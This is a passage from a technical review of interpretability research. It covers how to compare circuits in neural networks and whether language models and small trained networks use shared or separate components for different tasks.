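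A faithful circuit can also be incomplete. If a network contains two parallel routes to the answer, a circuit with only one of them may still score 1 for faithfulness. Wang and colleagues checked for this by disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the whole network, then comparing their performance. The two performed similarly when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found sets of heads that left a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Two behaviours that share both routes could therefore seem to have separate circuits if the search for each found a different route. Researchers could also mistake two mechanisms for one, because a single faithful circuit can combine both, as Rai and colleagues found when they mixed two tasks in one dataset.

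### Overlap and transfer

The simplest comparison of two circuits, say for IOI and Greater-Than, is to count the parts they share. The Jaccard index divides the number of parts in both circuits by the number in at least one:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If each circuit has 100 edges and they share 40, there are 160 different edges and the index is 40 / 160 = 0.25. If the whole network has 2,000 edges, each circuit contains 5 per cent of them, so two random selections of 100 edges would share about 5 out of 195 different edges, for an index of about 0.026.

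Two circuits can easily overlap more than random sets of components do, because some components are important for almost any task. MLP blocks make up about 4 per cent of the components of Llama-3.2-3B, but Li and Subramani found that they account for up to 41 per cent of a circuit. Random sets should therefore match the circuits in component types as well as size, as they do in ablation tests. To estimate how high the index could realistically go, researchers can find two circuits for the same task from separate samples of prompts.

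The index also depends on circuit size and on the method used. If a circuit of 100 edges lies wholly inside a circuit of 400, the index is also 0.25. When Li and Subramani used two different methods to find component circuits for the same task, the average index was 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks. Researchers should use the same method for both behaviours, because two methods may find different circuits even when the mechanism is the same.

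Transfer tests whether the shared parts are enough to perform both behaviours. Researchers run the IOI circuit on Greater-Than prompts, with everything outside the circuit corrupted, and compare its faithfulness with that of the Greater-Than circuit. Then they do the reverse. Transfer can work much better in one direction than the other, and moderate overlap does not predict the result. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* compared a circuit for naming a capital's country with one for naming a thing's category, such as gems for diamonds. The overlap index for their components was 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had only 0.2 on the category task.

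One-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other, or just that one circuit is bigger, as the category circuit was. A fair test therefore needs circuits of equal size and random circuits for comparison. To account for noise, Rai and colleagues count a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeds what they would expect from resampling the test prompts. The test must also keep only the edges that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components, as many studies do, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

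### Ablating one circuit and testing the other task

In cross-ablation, researchers disable the circuit for one task and measure performance on the other. This resembles the search for a double dissociation in patients. Li and Subramani summarise the result as a specificity gap, which is the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating other tasks' circuits. Suppose ablating the IOI circuit lowers IOI accuracy by 60 points, ablating the Greater-Than circuit lowers it by 55, and ablating a random set of parts lowers it by 10. Both circuits matter for IOI, but the gap is only 5 points, so neither is specific to it.

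Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used cross-ablation to look for shared parts. They chose eight heads in a small model, Pythia-410M, by their influence on yes/no answers to prompts containing different numbers of two letters. They gave the model 16 short reports in ordinary English, such as "the item is open", and asked which of two states had more support. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer lowered it by 0.8 points.

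Researchers also need to control for task difficulty, because ablation, like brain damage in patients, can produce a resource artefact, in which the harder task fails first. They can select prompts that the model answers by similar margins in both tasks, and ablate circuits of several sizes. They also need tasks that the model can do. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, GPT-2 small got 92 per cent of IOI prompts right but none of the addition problems.

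Two tasks may also share parts of a circuit because their answers have the same form. Mueller and colleagues include questions about the colour of a box and questions from school science, and the model answers both with a letter from A to D. Any overlap between the two circuits could therefore come from the components that choose a letter rather than from shared reasoning. An experimenter could test this by asking the science questions without answer options, or by adding a third task with lettered options but unrelated content.

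Finally, researchers should repeat the comparison with another ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* examines a tiny transformer, built to follow a known program, in which one edge carries only token positions. Setting that edge to zero destroys the information, so the edge belongs to the circuit. Patching it from another prompt leaves the positions unchanged, so the edge seems unnecessary. Two tasks that both require token positions would therefore share this edge under zero ablation but not under patching. Li and Subramani set activations to zero in their main experiments, then repeated the experiments with average values and reached the same conclusions.

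### Shared parts and shared computation

Even with these controls, none of the three comparisons shows that two tasks use a part in the same way. An MLP block may use different neurons to help choose a name in one task and a number in the other. The circuits would then overlap, each might work on the other task, and ablating the block would harm performance on both. Researchers can learn more about the computation by swapping internal states between runs and checking whether the output changes as a particular hypothesis predicts.

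Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one from the units to the tens. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carry. If researchers have correctly located the state that represents the carry, copying it from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best method produced the predicted answer in 65 per cent of such tests at the best layer, so this account of the model's addition is at most partly right.

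The same test can compare two behaviours, such as adding numbers written as digits and adding numbers written as words. A researcher would insert the state from "thirty plus forty-seven" into "17 + 25". An answer of 32 would be evidence that both behaviours represent the carry in the same form and use it in the same way. Li, Khargonekar and Shen showed that the same heads matter for letters and for English reports, but they patched the reports with activations from other reports, so they did not test whether the heads' states are interchangeable between the two tasks.

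An exchange also needs a control in which the supposedly relevant content stays the same. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads that detect the repeated name with outputs from other sentences. The logit difference fell sharply when the repeated name was in a different position in the other sentence, but less than a tenth as much when a different name was repeated in the same position. These heads therefore mainly pass on the repeated name's position rather than the name itself.

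In simple cases, the four comparisons should give the following results.

| | Overlap | Transfer | Cross-ablation | Interchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same parts, same computation | High | Succeeds | Harms both tasks | Succeeds |
| Same parts, different computations | High | Succeeds | Harms both tasks | Fails |
| Different parts, same computation | Low | Varies | Varies | Can succeed |
| Different parts, different computations | Low | Fails | Harms one task at a time | Fails |

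Interchange is the only test that gives different results for the top two rows. Results vary in the third row because the two sets of parts may be alternative routes that both tasks can use. Either circuit would then work on either task, and ablating one might do little harm.

A failed exchange is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a network could do the same computation for both tasks but encode the result differently. Finding no difference is also weak evidence unless the tests could have detected one. To check whether circuit comparisons can detect a difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that copying and answering from memory relied on different components in six of the trained models, and the circuit comparisons detected the difference in all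 six.

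## Do different tasks use different circuits in language models?

If a language model had a separate circuit for every task, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for evidence against such separation by comparing indirect object identification (IOI) with a colour-naming task. In the colour task, the prompt mentions a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks what colour the pencil is. The two tasks differ in grammar and subject matter, but both require the model to pick one of several words in the prompt and copy it.

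The researchers studied GPT-2 Medium with path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one attention head's direct effect on another head or on the output. They found that the IOI circuit from GPT-2 small also exists in this larger model, including the "inhibition" heads that steer attention away from the repeated name and the "mover" heads that copy the other one. In the colour task, many of the same heads detect that "pencil" appears twice, and many of the same movers copy the answer. The middle step differs in that three other heads send the movers information about which object the question concerns. This information directs the movers' attention towards the answer, whereas the inhibition heads direct it away from the repeated name. When the researchers stopped these three heads from attending to the object in the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, about what guessing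 among three colours would give.

Of the 32 different heads in the two circuits, 25 (78 per cent) are in both. The IOI circuit also has three inhibition heads and a "negative mover", which lowers the score of whatever word it attends to.

GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6 per cent of the colour prompts right, although it always named one of the three colours given. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over both right and wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5 per cent, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1 per cent.

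The experimenters used their own knowledge of which colours were wrong to change the inhibition heads, so the gain does not mean that the model could have found the answers itself. Better evidence comes from the mover heads, which attended less to the wrong colours after this change, as expected from the IOI circuit, although nobody had altered them directly. The inhibition and mover heads therefore seem to form a unit that works the same way in both tasks.

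Other tasks shared far fewer components. In the same model, an 18-component circuit for the Greater-Than task shared four components with the colour circuit and three with the IOI circuit. Sharing also declined in larger versions of GPT-2. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task's output, the IOI and colour tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet several of the IOI heads in GPT-2 XL also acted as movers in the colour task. A larger model has more heads that can do the same job, so two tasks may rely on different heads for similar computations.

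### Do grammar tasks share a circuit?

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* compares ten tasks in five models of two to eight billion weights. An influential but disputed account in neuroscience holds that the human brain has a language network that responds to words and grammar but not to arithmetic or to reasoning about other people's thoughts. The paper tests whether models have a similar network. Five of the tasks are "formal", meaning that they test the form of language, for example by requiring the model to make a verb agree with its subject or give the plural of an invented word. The other five are "functional", meaning that they require the model to use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city, tracking which box holds an apple, or solving the IOI and colour tasks. If models had a similar language network, circuits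 for formal tasks would overlap heavily with each other and little with those for functional tasks.

For each task, the researchers took the smallest set of top-scoring edges that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. These circuits contained between 0.7 and 3 per cent of a model's edges on average. The median overlap (the Jaccard index) was 0.11 between a formal and a functional task, 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between two functional ones. The circuits for different tasks therefore overlapped little, even within the same group. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. IOI, colour naming and box tracking overlapped by 0.27 on average, which supports the earlier finding that IOI and colour naming are related.

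All the circuits included every MLP block, and most of the edges common to all ten tasks ran from one MLP block to another. This shared backbone made up at least half of each circuit, but excluding it lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Functional circuits overlapped with formal ones even when the tasks involved no grammar, so English prompts alone don't explain the overlap. The circuits for sums written in digits and for repeating random tokens had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal ones.

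The results differed when the researchers tested each task's circuit on other tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 in the two directions across the groups. A clustering algorithm that grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them put all five formal tasks together, and did the same when the researchers built circuits from whole components or from single entries in a component's output.

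Overlap and transfer can disagree because overlap counts every edge equally, while transfer depends mostly on the edges with large effects. Two grammar circuits could have few edges in common but share some of the most important ones, which is why the study treats transfer as a valid measure of similarity. Even so, a circuit that recovers 11 per cent of the model's performance on another task is far from able to do that task. The formal tasks seem to have something in common, but they don't seem to share a single circuit.

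Other researchers have looked for language-selective units directly. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted a method from brain imaging. They compared each neuron's activation on sentences with its activation on lists of non-words and selected the neurons that differed most. Setting these neurons to zero harmed the model's performance. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* objects that some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A search for large differences tends to pick these out, and even a small disturbance to them can ruin performance at everything. The paper makes a similar objection to a "core linguistic region" that Zhang and colleagues located by zeroing weights, because they did not check that other abilities survived the damage, which is necessary to show that any unit is language-selective.

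### Forty-six tasks in four domains

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a much larger scale. They tested six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion weights, on 46 tasks in four domains. The language tasks cover grammar and word meaning, and the formal reasoning tasks cover arithmetic, logic and computer code. The physical tasks require judging, for instance, whether an object will float or sink, and the social tasks require judging how a person feels or what someone wants. Each domain corresponds to a network that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain, although many of these tasks have not been tested on people in a scanner.

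Each task consists of paired prompts, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The researchers used attribution patching to score every MLP neuron at the last token before the answer. They added up each neuron's scores across all of a task's examples and kept the 0.1 per cent of neurons that most favoured the right answer, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

The average overlap was 12.9 per cent between tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent between tasks in different domains. If the two sets of neurons are equal in size, tasks in the same domain share about 23 per cent of their selected neurons, and tasks in different domains share about 6 per cent. The researchers also used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups based on the overlaps, without the domain labels. The groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect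 match and 0 is the score expected by chance.

They then tested whether the neurons that mattered for one task also mattered for another. While the model worked on the second task, they replaced the activations of the first task's neurons with the values those neurons have on the other prompt in the pair. For example, a model solving "86 + 15" would receive activations from "86 + 16", but only in the neurons that mattered for another task, such as multiplication. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when the tasks came from different domains.

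| Domain | Number of tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain (points) | Accuracy drop in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 same-domain tests, counting each pair of tasks in both directions. If the four domains had equal weight, the average same-domain drop would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. In the social domain, the difference between the two kinds of drop was not statistically significant.

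The result for language is the most selective. Disturbing the language neurons lowered performance in other domains by less than half a point, which would be very unlikely if the search had found neurons that every task needs. This is stronger evidence of selectivity than the earlier work on language-selective units provides.

In a free-text example, Han and colleagues also asked one model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right when they set its language neurons to zero. When they did the same to its physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions. This is a double dissociation, though it comes from a single question.

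To test whether the prompts alone could have produced the pattern, the researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the others. Overlap was still higher within domains than across them, but the difference was much weaker, and nearly all of that difference came from language. The three reasoning domains did not separate. The prompts are therefore not enough to produce the four groups in a model that cannot do the tasks.

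This control cannot show what the larger models share between tasks in the same domain. GPT-2 small usually preferred the same answer for both prompts in a pair, so it neither reasoned correctly nor switched to the right answer. The larger models do both, and tasks in one domain could share neurons for reasoning or for switching answers.

Prompts in one domain tend to use similar words, so the researchers also measured how similar the tasks were in vocabulary and meaning, as a second control. Grouping the tasks by these measures matched the four domains much less well, with a best score of 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted greater neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for similarity. But the estimated effect was only 0.14 when they controlled for whole-sentence similarity, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the three simpler measures. Similar meaning may therefore explain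 a good part of the overlap, but not all of it.

### Do the same parts recur from one example to the next?

A set of important neurons is more informative about a task if the model uses the same ones each time. Li and Subramani tested whether models do this, using five models with up to four billion weights. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the top-scoring 10 per cent of the model's parts as the circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

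When circuits were made up of attention heads and MLP blocks, examples of the same task shared most of their parts. In the median case, the task's circuit covered 88.6 per cent of an example's circuit. But these circuits were not specific to their tasks, since ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit did. When circuits were made up of single MLP neurons, the task's circuit covered only 3.9 per cent of an example's circuit, but ablating it lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's circuit did. IOI was an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

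Component circuits have low specificity partly because most of their components come from a small set. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so a circuit with 10 per cent of them has about 24. Most of these turned out to be MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the 26 blocks must share at least 18, whatever the tasks are.

The Llama and Qwen models have more heads, and their circuits were more varied, but the components shared across tasks were still mostly MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests it did little on these prompts. The other two attended to the tokens that mattered in each task, such as digits in addition and names in IOI.

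Li and Subramani tested whether the components that differ between two circuits are specific to a task by ablating those found in only one of the circuits. For most tasks, this harmed other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and only 25 per cent of the accuracy on other tasks.

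Results on indirect object identification (IOI) suggest one reason why neurons recur so little. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis in Gemma 2 2B, using features identified by a separately trained network. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when they ablated the features shared by at least half of the IOI examples, but the correct name became far less probable when they ablated each example's own top features. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select a name vary with the example. If so, a circuit built only from recurring parts can leave out the parts that produce the answer.

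The overlap between circuits also depends on the method used to find them. For whole components, as shown above, the circuits that two methods found for the same task differed more than the circuits that one method found for two different tasks. For neurons, the task made more difference than the method. The circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task overlapped by 0.16, while circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except for the two sets of science questions. With both methods, neuron circuits were much more task-specific than component circuits.

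### How far do the results conflict?

Li and Subramani found that unrelated tasks share most of their components, while Han and colleagues found that they share few of their most important neurons. Both findings can be true. In the larger models, the four domains had mostly different important neurons, but most of these neurons were in the same middle and late layers, so a search that can only select or reject a whole MLP block would tend to select the same blocks for every domain. At the level of neurons, both studies found that unrelated tasks overlapped little and that damage was largely confined to related tasks.

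The two studies differ more in how they combine examples. Li and Subramani required a neuron to appear in at least half of the example circuits. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores across examples, so a neuron with a large effect in a tenth of the examples could outrank one with a small effect in all of them. Ranking neurons by their total scores always produces a top 0.1 per cent, even if no neuron recurs. The low recurrence in the small models is therefore compatible with the neat domains in the large ones. But some of the selected neurons must matter beyond a few examples, because disturbing the neurons from one task harmed performance on other tasks in the same domain.

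The results on grammar are harder to reconcile. In the ten-task study, pairs of formal tasks overlapped only about 1.4 times as much as pairs of one formal and one functional task. Among the 46 tasks, pairs of language tasks overlapped about ten times as much as pairs of one language and one reasoning task. The cutoff may be part of the reason, because the ratio of same-domain to cross-domain overlap changed considerably when Han and colleagues varied the share of neurons they kept.

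| Neurons kept | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

The circuits in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* had to be large enough to reproduce most of the model's performance, so they included the general components a task needs as well as those specific to it. Han and colleagues did not test whether their neurons could perform a task on their own, and a cutoff of 0.1 per cent leaves out most of what the task requires.

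The choice of tasks probably contributes too. Five of the eight language tasks in the larger study depend on grammatical number (singular or plural), and three of those are versions of one task, choosing the right noun after "this" or "these". Only two of the five formal tasks in the earlier study depend on number. A mechanism for grammatical number could therefore produce high overlap among the eight tasks, even if the model has no mechanism for language in general.

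Similar differences help to explain the 78 per cent overlap between IOI and colour naming. Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, in one small model, on two tasks chosen because their solutions looked alike. The effect of model size is less clear. Sharing fell as GPT-2 grew, but among the six larger models the ratio of same-domain to cross-domain overlap showed no steady trend. It was 3.5 in the smallest and 4.3 in the largest.

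### Are the four domains modules?

The main evidence for modularity is selective damage. Removing a module should have little effect on other functions, and disturbing 0.1 per cent of the neurons, those associated with one domain, harmed that domain about ten times as much as the others. This pattern appeared in all six models, and the pairs of tasks that overlapped most were mostly the same across models. The pattern also held across some large differences between prompts, with sums written in digits sharing neurons with sums written in words, and arithmetic sharing more neurons with computer code than with physical reasoning. Han and colleagues suggest that keeping these computations apart benefits a model by preventing interference between them.

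A weaker reading is that some neurons specialise by domain, within a network that all the domains use. The overlap figures fit this better. Two tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter of their selected neurons. Tasks in different domains share 3.0 per cent, which is too high to be an accident, since two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05 per cent if all neurons were equally likely to be selected.

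The specialised neurons are also only the most influential ones. At a cutoff of 5 per cent, the sets of neurons overlapped by 10.2 per cent across domains and 14.1 per cent within them. Larger sets must overlap more, as Han and colleagues note, but two random sets of that size would overlap by only about 2.6 per cent. In Qwen2.5-32B, disturbing the top 5 per cent lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and by 16.6 points elsewhere. Removing that many neurons to disable one kind of reasoning would therefore substantially damage the others.

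The accuracy drops are also larger than those from disabling the neurons, because the replacement activations came from a prompt with a different answer and so pushed the model towards a mistake. When the researchers used average activations instead, the drop within formal reasoning in Qwen2.5-32B shrank from 32.9 to 8.0 points, and the drop within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Accuracy still fell more within each domain than outside it. But the model could do most of the physical tasks without the normal activity of these neurons, which is surprising if they form the module for physical reasoning.

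It is also unclear what the neurons do. The researchers scored them only at the last token before the answer, so a neuron that helped to interpret the question at an earlier token would not have counted. Some of the selected neurons may turn a conclusion into a suitable word instead of helping to reach it. This is harder to rule out because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a new case and a short label as the answer.

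The evidence therefore supports specialisation by domain more strongly than it supports four separate modules. The existing tasks can also test the role of format, because three of the social tasks also give two solved examples and ask for a label. If the shared neurons mainly serve the format, these three tasks should overlap with the seven physical ones noticeably more than other social tasks do, whereas they should overlap no more than the others if the neurons serve physical reasoning.

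## When does training give separate tasks separate parts?

Training has led large language models to use partly different neurons for grammar and for physical reasoning, though nobody designed them to. How often training separates tasks in this way affects what we can infer from behaviour alone. Suppose one task gets harder for a model as prompts grow longer and another doesn't, and that 60 per cent of task pairs with separate parts differ in this way, compared with 30 per cent of pairs with shared parts. If training separates half of all task pairs, observing this difference raises the probability of separate parts from 50 to 67 per cent. If training separates only one pair in ten, the probability rises from 10 to 18 per cent, and shared parts remain much more likely.

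Researchers have studied the causes mostly in small networks, because they can train hundreds of them and change one condition at a time.

### Twenty tasks in one network

In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a single recurrent network on 20 tasks, most of which neuroscientists use with monkeys. In a recurrent network, the activity of the units at one moment feeds into their activity at the next. The tasks included responding in the direction of a stimulus, responding in the opposite direction, remembering a direction, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. An extra input indicated which task to do.

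To find out which of the 256 units served which tasks, Yang and colleagues defined a unit's task variance:

*TV*ᵢ(*A*) = variance of unit *i*'s noise-free response across the stimulus conditions of task *A*

If a unit's activity in task *A* is 1 for one stimulus and 3 for another, its task variance is 1. If its activity in task *B* is 2 for both stimuli, its task variance there is 0. A second measure compares the two tasks:

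*FTV*ᵢ(*A*, *B*) = (*TV*ᵢ(*A*) − *TV*ᵢ(*B*)) / (*TV*ᵢ(*A*) + *TV*ᵢ(*B*))

This unit scores 1 because it carries information about the stimulus only in task *A*. A unit equally involved in both tasks would score 0. Task variance misses any unit whose activity stays the same across stimuli, even if the task depends on it, so the researchers also disabled groups of units and measured how much performance fell.

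The units formed about 15 clusters, each involved mainly in some of the tasks. In two of the tasks, the network received stimuli through two channels and had to choose the stronger stimulus in one channel while ignoring the other. One group of units served the task for the first channel, another served the task for the second, and a third served both. Disabling either of the first two groups ruined only the task that group served, while disabling the third harmed every task that involved choosing between stimuli.

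Yang and colleagues then trained 256 networks with different designs. The number of clusters depended most on the activation function, which turns a unit's total input into its activity. More than 80 per cent of the networks with softplus or ReLU, which never give negative activities and have no upper limit, had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of those with tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, or with a version of tanh cut off at zero, had only two, the fewest the clustering method allowed.

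### Shared patterns of activity

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained similar networks on 15 tasks and studied how their activity changes over time. The activity of all the units at one moment is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and the weights and inputs determine where the point moves next. At a fixed point, the activity stays the same. The networks stored a direction using a ring of fixed points. The activity settled at the place on the ring that matched the direction and stayed near it after the stimulus ended. Driscoll and colleagues call a recurring pattern of this kind a dynamical motif.

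The network had to remember a direction in two tasks, then respond in that direction in one and in the opposite direction in the other. The researchers tested whether both tasks used the same ring by gradually blending the input that indicates one task into the input for the other. The ring survived at every step and moved smoothly, which suggests that both tasks used the same ring. When a motif such as this ring breaks up partway through a blend, the result is harder to interpret, because a different way of blending the inputs might have kept it intact.

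Tasks that required sorting stimuli into categories shared a different kind of memory, with one fixed point for each category. A few tasks, such as responding at once in the direction opposite to a stimulus, had their own motif. Disabling clusters also damaged particular steps of a task. In both direction-memory tasks, disabling one cluster left the network's processing of the stimulus almost unchanged but stopped the network from turning the memory into a response.

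These networks fall between having one mechanism for everything and having one per task. They had a set of reusable mechanisms, combined several of them for each task, and could use the same set for new tasks. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on two tasks, one that required responding in the opposite direction and one that required memory. They then froze all its weights except those for a new task input. The network learned to remember a direction and respond in the opposite one about as quickly as a network that had already learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to respond in the opposite direction learned the new task slowly or failed to learn it.

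Driscoll and colleagues also found similar clusters in tanh networks, but each cluster was spread across many units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla later confirmed this by ablating subspaces in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026). The activation function therefore seems to affect whether separate functions occupy separate units more than whether they separate at all. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that motifs that would interfere with each other need directions at right angles, and that individual units provide the best such directions when activity is penalised and can't be negative. This can't be the whole explanation, because tanh cut off at zero can't be negative either, and it rarely produced clusters in the 2019 experiment.

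### Separation without reuse

Driscoll's networks used one part for a step that several tasks shared. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, found that networks can fail to do this even in a very simple case. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that kept or removed each weight, aiming to preserve one chosen function with as few weights as possible. They treated the remaining weights as the module for that function.

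Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, which encourages sharing, but the weights for addition and the weights for multiplication overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers. When the researchers kept only the weights for addition, a feedforward network (one without recurrence) tended to add even when instructed to multiply.

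In another experiment, the network had to compute two sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate input and output units for each. The feedforward network received one pair of numbers at a time, so a single adding mechanism would have been enough for both sums.

| Weights kept | Accuracy on *a* + *b* | Accuracy on *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
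| All except those for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% |
| Only those for *c* + *d* | 1% | 100% |
| All except those for *c* + *d* | 92% | 21% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 1 per cent. The result is a double dissociation between two sums that seem to require the same ability. A network can learn the same operation twice, so two sets of parts do not necessarily indicate two kinds of ability.

Csordás and colleagues think networks rarely reuse a mechanism because it is hard to move information to it. To reuse one adding mechanism, the network would have to move *c* and *d* to where it adds *a* and *b*, in the same format, and then send the answer to a different output. In an ordinary network, the weights that move information also transform it, and training rarely produces weights that move it unchanged. Attention heads make this easier for a transformer, which may be why the same mover heads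 could serve both indirect object identification and colour naming. But attention doesn't guarantee reuse. A transformer that Csordás and colleagues tested on translating commands such as "jump twice" into a series of moves also depended on weights specific to particular combinations of commands.

### Conflicting demands

The most direct explanation for separation is that different tasks work best with different values of the same weights. Suppose task *A* works best when a weight is 1 and task *B* when it is −1, and each task's error is the squared distance from its best value. If the tasks share one weight, the total error is lowest when the weight is 0, where it is 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate weights can bring the error to zero, so training can reduce the error by separating the tasks if the network has room.

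Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), found that networks trained only to recognise objects were poor at recognising faces, and vice versa. The features that suit one task evidently don't suit the other. When they trained a network on both tasks, it developed largely separate systems for faces and objects, although nothing in its design required this.

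A more direct test is to force tasks to share parts of a network and measure how much performance drops. In 2018, Alexander Kell and colleagues did this with networks that recognised spoken words and musical genres. The networks had common early layers and then split into two branches, and the researchers tried every possible place for the split. Sharing the early layers did not reduce performance, but sharing the late ones did. Two tasks can therefore conflict in only part of a network, and they can have a common first stage and separate later ones.

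Tasks conflict most when they require different responses to the same input. Johnston and Fusi, in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, report that separation also arises in networks trained on such tasks, where context determines the right response.

### Independence and range

An older theory predicts that a network will represent two variables with separate neurons if the variables are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict the other. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that independence isn't necessary in networks where activity is penalised and can't be negative.

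Suppose one neuron represents a mixture of two variables, with activity *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *b*. The constant *b* has to be just large enough to keep the activity from falling below zero. Two separate neurons would have activities *s*₁ + *b*₁ and *s*₂ + *b*₂. If cost is the average squared activity, and the variables average zero and are uncorrelated, the mixed neuron is cheaper only when

*b*² < *b*₁² + *b*₂²

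If each variable ranges from −1 to 1, then *b*₁ and *b*₂ are both 1, and the right-hand side is 2. If both variables can be −1 at the same time, *b* must be 2 and its square is 4, so training favours separate neurons. But if the two are never very low together, and their sum never falls below −1.2, then *b* is 1.2 and its square is 1.44, so training favours mixing. The result depends on whether the extreme values of the variables occur together in the data. In one simulation, removing a single data point turned separate neurons into mixed ones.

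Dorrell and colleagues then trained nonlinear networks on images with one lit pixel. Each network had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions the pixel occupied within that region. When region and position were independent, different hidden units represented them, but only if the researchers penalised activity and large weights and prevented negative activity. Removing combinations of extreme values from the data produced many units that represented both, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlations that preserved the full range had less effect than removing the extremes. The theory applies to variables such as position rather than to whole tasks, so it only indirectly supports predictions about whether addition and grammar will separate.

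### Pressure for sparsity

A network may also separate its tasks because training penalises connections. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, tested this with a network that had to calculate *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*) from the same two inputs. They compared penalties on the weights. An L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, and an L2 penalty adds up their squares. As a weight *w* shrinks, the L2 penalty pushes it towards zero more weakly, in proportion to *w*, but the L1 penalty keeps pushing with the same strength and can remove the weight altogether.

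Shi and colleagues scored how strongly each important weight's influence was concentrated on one calculation. In the deepest of three blocks of hidden-layer weights, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong L1 penalty. An L2 penalty of the same strength produced much less specialisation. The first block remained largely shared in every condition. Each calculation had its own output units, which may have made separation easier in the deeper layers, but the network without a penalty had them too, so the rise in the score came from the penalty.

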